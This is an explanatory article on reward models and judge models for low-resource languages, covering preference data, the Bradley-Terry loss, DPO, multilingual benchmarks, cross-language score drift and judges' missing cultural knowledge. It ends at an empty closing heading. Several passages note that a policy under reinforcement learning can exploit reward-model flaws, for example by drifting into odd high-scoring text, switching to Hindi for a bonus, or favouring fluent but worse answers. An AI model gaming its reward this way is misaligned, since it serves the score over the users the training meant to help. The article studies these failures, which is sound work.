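# Training multilingual reward models: preference data for low-resource languages

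## Reward models, preference data and low-resource languages

A reward model scores the quality of a language model's answer or picks the better of two answers. To make a chatbot, developers first train a language model on a large body of text and on examples of instructions with good replies. They then use a reward model to steer it towards the answers that people prefer. People can't grade every answer that a training run produces, so the reward model scores them instead.

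Most reward models learn from judgements about English answers, though people use chatbots in many other languages. For many languages, almost no judgements exist to learn from. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tested reward models in 23 languages besides English with *M-REWARDBENCH* and found that the models scored lower on average than in English.

### From preference pairs to a trained policy

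The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt and two answers, with a label that marks one answer as preferred and the other as rejected. Here is a very small one in Irish. The prompt asks for a translation of "That is a wonderful relief", and the answers are:

- *Is iontach an faoiseamh é sin.* (preferred)
- *Is iontach an faoiseamh í sin.* (rejected)

The two sentences differ in one pronoun. *Faoiseamh*, "relief", is a masculine noun and takes *é*, while *í* is the feminine form. The sentences come from a grammar test that McInerney, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Qomhrá*, used on their Irish-English language model, but they would work equally well as a preference pair. A labeller who doesn't know Irish could only guess which is correct. Most real pairs are longer and differ in several ways at once. One answer may be more accurate and the other more fluent, for example, but the label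 records only which answer was preferred, not why.

Once a team has enough pairs, it makes the reward model by fine-tuning an existing language model, called the base model, until its scores agree with the labels. The team then uses the reward model to train the policy, which is the language model it wants to improve. The policy generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, although the humans have usually finished their work before the policy's training starts, so they aren't there to correct any mistakes the reward model makes, such as confusing *é* with *í*.

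### The Bradley-Terry loss

A label says which answer won, but the reward model has to output a number. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, for ranking things from pairwise comparisons, connects the two. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The difference between the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer is the reward gap, and the formula turns that gap into a probability that a labeller would prefer the first answer:

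P = σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The function σ is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training makes this probability as high as possible across the labelled pairs, which amounts to minimising the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.4 and the rejected one 0.2. The gap is 1.2, the probability is 0.77 and the loss, using the natural logarithm, is 0.26. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.23 and the loss would rise to 1.46.

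The slope of the loss with respect to the gap determines how strongly each pair changes the model. Its magnitude is 1 − P, which is 0.23 for the correctly ranked pair above and 0.77 for the reversed one, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly change it more. Unfortunately, a mislabelled pair can produce the same strong correction, because the loss is calculated the same way whether the error is in the label or in the model's ranking.

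The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.4 and 100.2 give the same loss as 1.4 and 0.2. Because both answers in a pair reply to the same prompt, the loss does not set a common zero point across prompts or languages. An Irish answer and an English answer that both score 1.4 may therefore differ in quality.

### How the scores steer the policy

The policy does not simply chase the highest score. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, who study training with very few pairs in the target language, give the usual objective. The policy's training maximises the average, over prompts and over the policy's own answers, of

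r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under a reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before this stage. The constant β controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference. With β at 0.1, an answer that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model loses 0.23 from its score, so a score of 1.4 becomes about 1.17. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for answers somewhat like those it was trained on. Without it, the policy can drift into strange text that happens to score well.

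### Three kinds of reward model

Developers usually train scalar reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss, but they can also get preferences from a language model through judge models or implicit rewards. The table below includes all three types, which Gureja and colleagues call classifier, generative and implicit reward models, respectively.

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | How developers train it |
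|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | A prompt and one answer | One number | Usually with the Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs |
| Judge model | A prompt, often two answers, and instructions for judging | A written verdict, often with reasons | Sometimes not at all beyond general chat training; otherwise by further training on judging tasks |
| Implicit reward | A prompt and one answer, which two models process | One number, computed from the two models' probabilities | By training a policy directly on preference pairs |

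A scalar reward model is a language model with its last layer changed to output a score for the whole answer instead of probabilities for the next word.

A judge model keeps its ability to write. *IndoPref* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025), a preference dataset for Indonesian, includes a typical judging prompt. It contains the task, the user's input, the two answers and a rubric, and the judge must give an explanation and then choose "Response 1" or "Response 2". Because the judge can be an ordinary chat model, a team can try one in a new language without any preference pairs, but it needs labelled pairs to check whether the verdicts are good. Writing out reasons also takes more computation than producing a number.

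An implicit reward comes from comparing a preference-trained model with the reference model it started from. An answer gets a high score if training has made it much more likely. This requires no scoring layer or judging prompt.

### DPO and best-of-n

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate scalar reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward function, the policy that maximises the objective above gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving that for the reward gives

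r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The remaining term, β times the log of the probability ratio, is the implicit reward, and DPO puts it into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of r. If β is 0.5 and training has made the preferred answer four times as likely as it was under the reference model and the rejected answer half as likely, the implicit rewards are 0.69 and −0.35, the gap is 1.04, and the loss is 0.30.

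DPO is simpler to run than reinforcement learning. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* that DPO doesn't need to keep a reward model in memory or have the policy write new answers during training. Their experiments still used a reward model beforehand to rank the machine-written answers that became DPO's preferred and rejected examples, so the reward model's mistakes could reach the policy through the labels.

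Best-of-n uses a reward model without training the policy. The policy generates n answers to the same prompt, say 16, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This takes more compute at the time of use, since the policy writes n answers to deliver one. Best-of-n can only choose among the answers the policy writes, so it helps little when all n are in broken Irish.

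### What counts as a low-resource language

A low-resource language has little digital text and little labelled data. Researchers draw the line in different places, and the most common reference is a classification by Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They sorted languages into six classes by how much unlabelled text and labelled data each had. They measured unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages, and labelled data by the number of datasets in two large catalogues, those of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association.

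| Class | Resources | Examples | Number of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, "The Left-Behinds" | Virtually no text or labelled data | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Wallisian | 2,191 |
| 1, "The Scraping-Bys" | Some text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Fijian, Greenlandic, Bhojpuri | 222 |
| 2, "The Hopefuls" | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Lao, Irish, Swahili, Amharic | 19 |
| 3, "The Rising Stars" | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew, Bengali, Afrikaans | 28 |
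| 4, "The Underdogs" | About as much text as class 5, less labelled data | Russian, Korean, Vietnamese, Dutch | 18 |
| 5, "The Winners" | Plenty of both | English, Spanish, German, Japanese, French | 7 |

Sources differ on whether class 3 languages count as low-resource. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) puts most low-resource languages in classes 0 to 3, whereas Joshi and colleagues, when comparing language structures, group classes 0 to 2 as languages with limited or no data. A claim about "low-resource languages" can therefore rest on evidence from Indonesian, which has over 200 million speakers, from Zulu, or from neither. Afrikaans is the only African language in class 3 and the rest are in lower classes, so a study that includes nothing below class 3 may leave out nearly all African languages.

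The classes also predate modern language models, as Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) note in *BYOL*. They propose four tiers based on how many words a language has in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web text. "Extreme-low" means up to 5 million words, "low" up to 2 billion, "mid" up to 100 billion, and "high" anything above that. Chichewa, a Bantu language of Malawi, and Māori are in the low tier, and Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, is in the extreme-low one. Having many speakers doesn't guarantee much text. Saraiki has millions of speakers but very little web presence, while Icelandic has a strong one.

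Neither scheme counts preference pairs. This is an important gap for training reward models, because a language can have a lot of text but almost no preference data. McInerney and colleagues call Irish low-resource chiefly because it lacks labelled data that others may freely use. Lin and colleagues use Romanian as their example of a low-resource language, and Wiyono and colleagues knew of no earlier preference dataset written and labelled by native Indonesian speakers.

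### Why preference data are scarcer than text

Web crawlers can collect ordinary text that people wrote for their own reasons, but preference pairs almost always have to be created deliberately. Each pair requires a prompt that a speaker of the language would plausibly write, two answers worth comparing, and a competent person to choose between them.

The Indonesian dataset shows how much labour this work takes. Native speakers prepared 522 prompts, five language models answered each one, and two groups of annotators rated every answer for relevance and for fluency on a five-point scale. Wiyono and colleagues built 4,099 pairs from these ratings, which numbered at least 10,440. This was possible only because the five models could already write usable Indonesian. In a language like Inuktitut, the process fails when the models generate answers. Zamir and colleagues report that models trained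 on so little text produce unintelligible output, and a reward model learns nothing useful from a choice between two unintelligible answers.

Competent labellers can be hard to find even for a language with official status. McInerney and colleagues report that 40% of people in Ireland's 2022 census said they speak Irish, but only a tenth of those said they speak it very well. Second-language speakers are a much larger pool than native speakers. However, when one native speaker and one second-language speaker ranked six language models by the quality of their Irish, they agreed on the best model but on little else. Each ranked second the model that the other ranked last. Two people are too few to establish how well second-language speakers' labels can substitute for native speakers' labels, but I find the mismatch worrying.

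Even the large multilingual collections contain little preference data for low-resource languages. *mR3* (2025), which describes the training data for a multilingual judge model, draws on about 140,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. The votes span 126 languages, but 52% are in English, and another 22% are in Polish, Russian and Chinese. The other 122 languages average roughly 300 votes each. A second source, HelpSteer3-Preference, has about 40,000 human-labelled pairs in only 13 languages.

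A team that wants a reward model for a low-resource language typically starts with tens of thousands of English pairs and few or none in the target language. Lin and colleagues work with 100. A model with billions of parameters can memorise 100 pairs without learning much about what makes an answer good in Romanian or Irish. The team can train on the English pairs and hope the judgements carry over. It can also pay native speakers for new pairs, translate its English pairs, or ask a stronger language model to write pairs in the target language. These options differ greatly in price and in the errors they introduce, and the team often has to divide its budget among them before it has enough labelled data to measure how well any reward model judges answers in that language.

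## How reward models are tested outside English, and how far they fall short

A test for a reward model, much like its training data, is a set of preference pairs for which people have already decided which answer is better. The model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores that answer higher, and guessing gives 50%. RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, is a well-known English test of this kind. Much of the evidence about other languages comes from M-RewardBench, a translated version of it.

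### Building M-RewardBench

Gureja and colleagues translated the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench with Google Translate. People checked the translations and removed pairs with several errors, as well as pairs that only make sense in English, such as a request for two words that rhyme with "moon". They also removed questions about Excel functions and software libraries, because machine translation handles them badly. This left 2,869 pairs in each language: 296 in Chat, 407 in Chat-Hard, 736 in Safety and 1,430 in Reasoning.

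The labels still came from English. To check whether they still held after translation, Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose the better answer in a sample of pairs. The speakers agreed with the labels on 80% to 87% of pairs before the cleaning and on 94% to 98% after it. Most disagreements were over Safety pairs in which a speaker had chosen a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. The researchers discussed these cases with the speakers and updated labels, so part of the rise in agreement came from settling disputes rather than from removing bad translations.

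Google Translate produced the benchmark's translations and people only checked and filtered them, though *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) calls the benchmark fully human-translated. The number of languages is unclear. Gureja and colleagues report 23 besides English, which fits their total of 66,787 pairs, but their results table has 22 columns. They may have counted Chinese twice, since their list of languages gives it two scripts and two resource classes, but they don't explain the difference.

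### The results of 2024

All 23 models for which Gureja and colleagues published results scored lower on the multilingual benchmark than on the English original. Scores fell by 3% on average for judge models and by more than 8% for scalar and implicit reward models. The largest drop was 6% among judge models and over 13% among each of the other two kinds. Size explains some of this gap, because the judge models included GPT-4 Turbo and several with 70 billion parameters or more, while most of the scalar and implicit ones had 13 billion or fewer. However, Gemma 2 9B, a small judge model, also performed consistently, with accuracies between 74.3% and 77.8% in every language.

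Among the ten best models, average accuracy fell by 6.2 points in Chat, 5.6 in Chat-Hard, 6.0 in Safety and 2.3 in Reasoning. The losses in Chat were uneven. Seven judge models lost less than 3 points each, but URM Llama 3.1 8B, a scalar reward model, and Tülu 2 13B DPO, an implicit one, each lost more than 20. Accuracy probably fell least in Reasoning because whether a calculation is correct doesn't depend on the language.

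Some models also varied a lot from one language to another. Tülu 2.5 13B RM, a scalar reward model, got 75.2% in Portuguese but only 56.3% in Hindi, which isn't far above guessing. GPT-4 Turbo varied much less, from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French.

Accuracy doesn't show whether a model gives the same verdict on the same pair in two languages. A model that is right on 80% of pairs in both English and Hindi could agree with itself on all of them, or on only 60% if its mistakes fall on different pairs. Gureja and colleagues therefore compared each model's verdicts with its own English verdicts, using Cohen's kappa. This statistic corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

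κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs with the same verdict in both languages, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If the two possible verdicts are equally common, p_e is 0.5, so agreement on 80% of pairs gives a kappa of 0.6.

No model reached a score of 1, which would mean perfect agreement with its English verdicts, and the more accurate models weren't always the more consistent ones. Gemma 2 9B was almost five points more accurate than Llama 3 70B, but Llama 3 70B's verdicts matched its English ones more often. In Indonesian, the six judge models that Gureja and colleagues examined in detail often showed weak or even negative agreement with their English verdicts, mostly in the Chat category.

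Part of the shortfall comes from the translations. Gureja and colleagues made a second version of the benchmark with NLLB 3.3B, an open translation model that generally does worse than Google Translate. Accuracy was 1% to 3% higher on the Google version. This difference is about as large as the average drop for judge models, so a small drop in one language may reflect poor translation as much as a poor judge. The problem should get worse in languages that translation software handles badly, which usually have little data.

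Gureja and colleagues also found that models tended to do better in languages with more resources, but the trend is loose. Averaged over all 23 models in their full results, scores in Indonesian, which is in class 3 of the Joshi scheme, are about four points higher than in Hindi and Persian, both in the higher-resource class 4. Script may be part of the reason, since models did best in the Latin and Cyrillic scripts.

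### Scores since then

Newer models do much better. In an appendix, *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) reports M-RewardBench scores for the reward model and two judges used in its training experiments. The table compares these with scores from 2024.

| Model | Kind | Average accuracy outside English | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | Implicit | 68.1% | Gureja and colleagues |
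| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 76.2% | Gureja and colleagues |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Judge | 83.5% | Gureja and colleagues |
| Magistral Small 2509 | Judge | 78.9% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 88.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Judge | 90.8% | Zhang and colleagues |

The Skywork model has just 8 billion parameters and was trained only on English preference data, but it beats the best judge model of 2024 by almost five points. A scalar reward model therefore doesn't have to fall far behind outside English, at least on these pairs.

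The Skywork model does better in some languages than in others. It averages 90.7% over German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese, and about 87.3% over the rest. Qwen3.6 is more even, at 91.3% and 90.6%. Zhang and colleagues' table has no English column, so it doesn't show how much either model loses relative to English. RewardBench has been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on some of its pairs.

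### What translated pairs leave out

M-RewardBench is a poor test of reward models in low-resource languages because it includes hardly any. Gureja and colleagues list four of its languages in resource class 5, twelve in class 4 and six in class 3 (Arabic, Greek, Hebrew, Indonesian, Romanian and Ukrainian). Apart from a stray 0 beside Chinese, no language is listed below class 3. Even a score of 90% on this benchmark wouldn't show that a reward model is useful in Swahili, Amharic or Irish.

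Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, don't count any of these languages as low-resource. They added Bengali and Kazakh in MM-JudgeBench, their test for judge models that take images as well as text. It has more than 60,000 pairs in 25 languages, which Gemini 3 Pro translated from English. On its general image questions, GPT-5 scored 81.7% in English and 80.6% in Kazakh, while Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 54.6% and 51.9%. These gaps are small, but Kazakh is only one language, and Gemini can translate into it, which is not true of every language with little text.

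Translation also narrows what a benchmark can test. Google Translate produced both answers in nearly every M-RewardBench pair, so they tend to be about equally fluent and differ mainly in content. A model can score well even if it can't detect wrong pronouns or phrasing that sounds foreign. The labels also come from English, so they miss cases where Indonesians and Americans would prefer different answers. Pairs that native speakers write and label themselves, such as those in IndoPref, can capture these differences.

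One small part of the benchmark does test language quality, using 800 pairs of translations between English and either German or Chinese. Human ratings determined which translation in each pair was better. GPT-4o picked the better German translation 95% of the time when the two differed clearly in quality, but only 61% of the time when their ratings were closer. German is among the best-resourced languages, so models are likely to judge small differences in Zulu poorly.

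Son, Yoon and colleagues designed most of *MM-Eval* (2024) around problems specific to multilingual text instead of just translating an English test. Its five core subsets cover 18 languages, and a sixth covers 122 but tests only language consistency, so most of the languages are tested on only that skill. They found that models which judge English well had considerable room for improvement in other languages, and were unfair and inconsistent in lower-resource ones. Results on MM-Eval also tracked best-of-n rankings more closely than results on other benchmarks did. However, MM-Eval is not a parallel benchmark like M-RewardBench, so researchers cannot use it to compare a model's verdicts on the same pair in two languages.

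### Why scores from two languages don't compare

Accuracy measures only how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Many uses depend on the score itself, such as keeping every training example above a cut-off or blocking every answer below one. A score of 2 must then mean the same thing in Hindi as in English, and Bradley-Terry training gives no reason to expect that.

The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding some amount c(x) to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. Suppose c(x) is 0 for English prompts and 2 for Hindi ones. An English pair that scores 1.4 for the preferred answer and 0.2 for the rejected one then has the same loss as its Hindi translation, which scores 3.4 and 2.2. The model ranks both pairs correctly, so it has perfect accuracy on them. But with a cut-off of 2, the rejected Hindi answer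 passes and the preferred English one fails.

This matters only for some uses. Best-of-n compares answers to one prompt, so c(x) cancels out. It also cancels in the policy's training objective, because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answers the policy should favour. Zhang and colleagues use similar reasoning for DPO, arguing that a reward model only has to rank answers consistently within each language, even if its scores aren't comparable between languages.

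The argument doesn't hold when answers to the same prompt can be in different languages. If a reward model adds a bonus to Hindi answers whatever language the prompt is in, the bonus no longer cancels when a Hindi answer is compared with one in another language. A policy could then raise its score by switching to Hindi.

### Higher scores for lower-resource languages

The loss allows scores to diverge between languages, but it doesn't determine whether they will or in which direction. Zhou and colleagues measured both by giving eight models the same prompts and answers from RewardBench and M-RewardBench in 23 languages, including English. Four of the models were judges that rated answers from 1 to 5, and four were scalar reward models.

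All eight models gave significantly different scores to different languages. The judge models' averages differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points across languages, with Hindi and Hebrew at the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. The scalar reward models ranked the languages similarly, with English lowest of all. Oddly, their scores were higher for languages that make up less of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, even though the models handle those languages less well. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean a perfectly reversed order.

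The models agreed more on which languages were at the extremes than on how the rest ranked. Zhou and colleagues correlated the language averages between pairs of models. Two models built on the same Llama base reached 0.59, but some pairs from different families were near zero. The size of the shift in one model is therefore a poor predictor of its size in another.

A scalar reward model's scores can shift enough between languages to change decisions. Zhou and colleagues set one cut-off for all languages, at the middle of each model's scores in a category. The share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages, and by up to 34 points even in cases with accuracy above 95%.

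In the Safety category, Skywork-LLaMA-8B ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly, but 23% of English answers passed the cut-off, compared with 67% of Ukrainian ones. In one pair, the prompt asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The better answer challenges the premise and the worse one accepts it. The model ranked them correctly in both languages, but it scored the worse answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so that answer passed the cut-off only in Ukrainian.

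Two newer judge models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same tendency, and the share of answers that passed differed by 14 to 33 percentage points.

The results for the judge models need some caution because Zhou and colleagues translated the rating instructions along with the answers, and translating the instructions can change scores by itself. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, found that translating the instructions into the language of the answer raised Gemma 3's average by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. The scalar reward models provide better evidence because they received no instructions. Machine translation is a smaller worry because errors in the Hindi text would normally lower a score, though some other quality of translated text might raise it.

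Zhang and colleagues found much less drift when they used the newer Skywork reward model to score two language models' own answers in English, Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. For one of the language models, average scores differed between languages by at most about 0.9 points, against a typical spread of 6 points within each language. This is consistent with the results of Zhou and colleagues, who also found Western European languages close together. Neither study includes a language below class 3, so extending the trend from Hindi and Hebrew to Yoruba would be a guess.

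Zhou and colleagues suspect that uncertainty pushes scores up. They measured how improbable each answer was under the scalar reward model's base model, adding up the surprise over all its tokens (the word pieces a model reads). Languages with more surprising answers got higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But this total also grows with the number of tokens, and tokenizers split less familiar languages into more pieces. The surprise per token was nearly the same in all 23 languages, so the models may be responding partly to length. Other measures of uncertainty, which don't use token probabilities, also rose with the scores. Yet uncertainty is at best part of the explanation, because the more surprising chat answers within a single language mostly got lower scores, and the language still helped to predict the score after controlling for surprise.

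The simplest remedy is to subtract a separate offset for each language, which reduced the difference in pass rates by 61% on average. This requires language-identification software, which can mislabel mixed text. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English sentences, a common tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English. Those prompts were then held to the more lenient English cut-off, and the share that passed rose from 50% to 75%.

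### Agreement with people in low-resource languages

None of these tests has speakers of a low-resource language check whether the model's verdicts are right, and few studies do. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, that used judge models in multilingual or low-resource settings. Nineteen included at least one language from classes 0 to 3, but only 13 included one from classes 0 to 2. The papers covered three languages from sub-Saharan Africa (Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba), none from the Pacific, and no indigenous languages of the Americas.

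Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with people or with trusted labels in at least one language, but often that language was an easy one. One team built a judge for conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese and checked it against human ratings only in English. Eight papers made no such comparison, including three that judged text in low-resource languages. A paper on Nepali, for example, used GPT-4o as its only judge and justified this by citing earlier work on the model's multilingual coverage.

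Where researchers did check, judges usually agreed less with people in low-resource languages. The review cites Watts and colleagues, who found in 2024 that judges and people agreed less when they scored answers one at a time, particularly in Bengali and Odia. They also agreed less on answers with cultural nuances. Hada and colleagues found in the same year that GPT-4 leaned towards high scores when human opinions differed, most of all in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. This suggests that at least some of the higher scoring that Zhou and colleagues measured is real error. Their own experiment couldn't show that because it had no human scores with which to check whether the Hindi ratings were too high or the English ones too low.

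Mehrabi and colleagues tried nine ways of prompting four open judge models in 27 languages, 18 of which they class as low-resource. Most of their roughly one million scores are for human-written reference texts, which show how consistent a judge is but not whether it can tell good text from bad. Only SSA-MTE, a set of 12,565 machine translations involving African languages, comes with human quality scores to compare against. On this set, the rank correlation between the judges' scores and the human scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.46, depending on the judge and the prompt.

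These correlations are hard to compare with an accuracy of 90%. If both sets of scores followed a normal distribution, a judge with a correlation of 0.22 would order about 57% of randomly drawn pairs as people do, and one with 0.46 about 66%. The comparison with M-RewardBench still isn't fair, because random pairs include many near ties and human ratings contain errors. Even so, a team that used such a judge to label preference pairs in these languages should expect many wrong labels.

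Prompting can make a large difference, but no prompt works best for every judge. With instructions in the language of the translation, Gemma 3 reached a correlation of 0.455, the best that Mehrabi and colleagues report for the African translations, while Aya Expanse had the worst, 0.219. In Yoruba, switching to these instructions lowered Aya Expanse's average score by 2.16 points on a five-point scale. Native speakers had checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so bad instructions may explain some of the poor results. A team without a Yoruba speaker would have trouble telling whether the prompt or the judge was at fault.

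## What a judge model needs to know

Judge models grade text in African languages poorly, possibly because their instructions are bad or because they have too little knowledge of the languages or the places where people speak them. The second explanation fits a more general claim that a judge needs richer knowledge and stronger generalisation than a model that only follows instructions.

No study appears to have tested this claim by measuring both needs side by side. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), a study of automatic judging in Korean, has arguments for both sides. It says that "evaluating a problem necessitates solving it", which would mean a judge needs at least as much knowledge as the model it grades. But it disputes the assumption that a judge needs native proficiency in Korean.

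### From answering to judging

An instruction-following model can answer with what it knows. Asked for a short story set in an Indonesian city, it can write about traffic and rain and leave out anything it is unsure of, but a judge has to assess whatever the story contains. *JuICE* (2026), a test of how well judge models find cultural errors, gives the example of a story that presents the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell. Indonesian readers associate that scent with funerals and ceremonies. A judge has to know this to penalise the mistake, whereas a model writing a story may avoid it by luck.

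An answer may contain a wrong date, a pronoun of the wrong gender, or a greeting that is too familiar for an elderly relative. A judge model needs to recognize all such errors to grade many answers, whereas a model writing one acceptable answer needs only one set of facts and phrases that work.

A judge needs to generalise because the policy's answers change during training, so a judge that was accurate at the start may face kinds of answers it has never seen. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* that traditional reward models generalise poorly and need labelled examples from every stage of the policy's training. Reinforcement learning also, in effect, searches for answers that the judge overrates, whereas a chatbot meets unfamiliar prompts from users who aren't normally trying to make it fail.

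Some evidence suggests that judges can assess unfamiliar answers. *Self-Judge* (2024) found that judges trained on one model's answers generally also outperformed an untrained baseline on other models' answers. However, it measured agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people, and none of those other models had been trained to score well with the judges.

A judge model that lacks a fact it needs to evaluate an answer must still give a verdict, so it may rely on surface features such as length or fluency. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* lists a preference for longer answers regardless of quality as a known failure of judges in English.

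### What a missing fact costs

Suppose that a judge knows the fact it needs in a share k of pairs and always ranks those pairs correctly. In the remaining pairs it is right with probability q. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × q

The table shows four cases in which the judge knows the fact 60% of the time.

| What the judge does without the fact | q | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 0.5 | 80% |
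| Prefers the more fluent answer, which is the worse one in 70% of these pairs | 0.3 | 72% |
| Prefers the more fluent answer, which is the worse one in 30% of these pairs | 0.7 | 88% |
| Prefers the more fluent answer, which is the worse one in 90% of these pairs | 0.1 | 64% |

The judge has the same knowledge in every row, but its accuracy ranges from 64% to 88%. A good benchmark score may therefore mean only that the benchmark's better answers also tend to be more fluent.

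The judge's mistakes also all favor fluent answers. At 72% accuracy, it chooses a fluent but worse answer in 28 of every 100 pairs. A policy trained on these judgments can learn to write more answers of that kind. If the fluent answer is the worse one in 90% of the unknown pairs instead of 70%, accuracy falls to 64%, even though the judge's knowledge hasn't changed.

### Planted errors in Korean

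The Korean study tests for missing knowledge fairly directly. The researchers wrote 90 prompts, mostly about Korean culture, collected answers from 31 language models, and had two people score each answer from 1 to 5. The resulting dataset, KUDGE, includes 818 pairs in which one answer scored above 3 and the other 2 or less.

For a second set of pairs, the researchers took answers that people had scored above 4 and had an annotator insert false information. They kept the 54 altered answers that all three reviewers recognised as wrong and paired each with its original. The two answers in each pair are nearly identical, so their style gives a judge little help in choosing between them.

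| Model | Kind | Ordinary Korean pairs | Pairs with a planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Judge | 89.1% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 87.8% | 66.7% |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | Scalar | 89.1% | 42.6% |
| FsfairX-RM-8B | Scalar | 90.2% | 38.9% |

The planted errors lowered the judge models' scores by about 21 points and the scalar reward models' scores by about 50. With only 54 pairs, random guessing could easily do as badly as the two scalar models, which chose correctly 23 and 21 times. These models probably couldn't detect the errors at all, but the result doesn't show that they favored responses containing errors.

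The judges' written reasons are more informative. GPT-4o identified the real error in 26 pairs and Claude in 32. If they chose correctly in all of those pairs, GPT-4o was right in only 10 of the other 28 and Claude in 5 of the other 22, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4o also invented a reason for its verdict in 13 pairs, and Claude did so in 16. This resembles the judge that follows fluency in the example above, although *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* doesn't establish which features the two models relied on.

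Both judges did much worse when they graded an altered answer without seeing the original. Each detected only 9 of the 54 errors. GPT-4o detected 1 of the 34 errors that the annotator had introduced by changing a single word, and Claude detected none.

Missing knowledge is a problem in English too. KUDGE also has 99 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, in both languages, to questions from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. None of the four large judge models reached 65% accuracy in either language, and the four scalar reward models averaged between 10% and 27% across the two languages. The researchers suggest that the scalar models were too small for such questions. But a model that can't solve a question should still pick the correct solution about half the time, so something in the incorrect solutions must have led the scalar models to score them higher.

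Using several judges doesn't necessarily help. *Challenges and Recommendations* criticises the widespread reliance on a single judge, but if every judge lacks a relevant fact, combining their verdicts won't supply it. When the Korean study combined the verdicts of two to six large models, accuracy rose only slightly and stayed below that of GPT-4o alone. The models' scores were too similar for them to correct each other's mistakes.

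### Errors that native speakers notice

The judges in the Korean study date from 2024, but newer ones still miss many errors. For *JuICE*, three language models wrote 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice for readers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Some were in English and some in Korean, Indonesian or Bengali. Another model removed grammatical errors so that they wouldn't dominate the results. Native speakers and two judge models then marked passages that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong, and the researchers kept the 7,470 errors that all the human checkers accepted.

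The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of these errors, and 46% of the passages it marked were on the list. GPT-5.5 did almost as well. The six best judges found between 36% and 72% of mistakes in the language itself. But they noticed only 19% to 31% of the cases where an answer left out something that local readers would consider essential. A judge can't notice an omission like this unless it knows what the answer should have included.

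The researchers added definitions and examples of each kind of error to Gemma 4 31B's prompt. The model then found 39% of the errors, up from 34%, but the share of its marked passages that were on the list fell from 60% to 52%. They conclude that a prompt can help a model use the cultural knowledge it has but can't replace knowledge it lacks.

These figures may make the judges look somewhat worse than they are. If a judge finds a real error that the native speakers missed or disagreed about, that finding counts as a false alarm. A judge that compares two answers also doesn't have to find every error, only enough to tell which is better. On the other hand, Indonesian and Bengali are in class 3 of the Joshi scheme, and judges probably know less about the cultures of languages in lower classes.

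### The case for judges that know less

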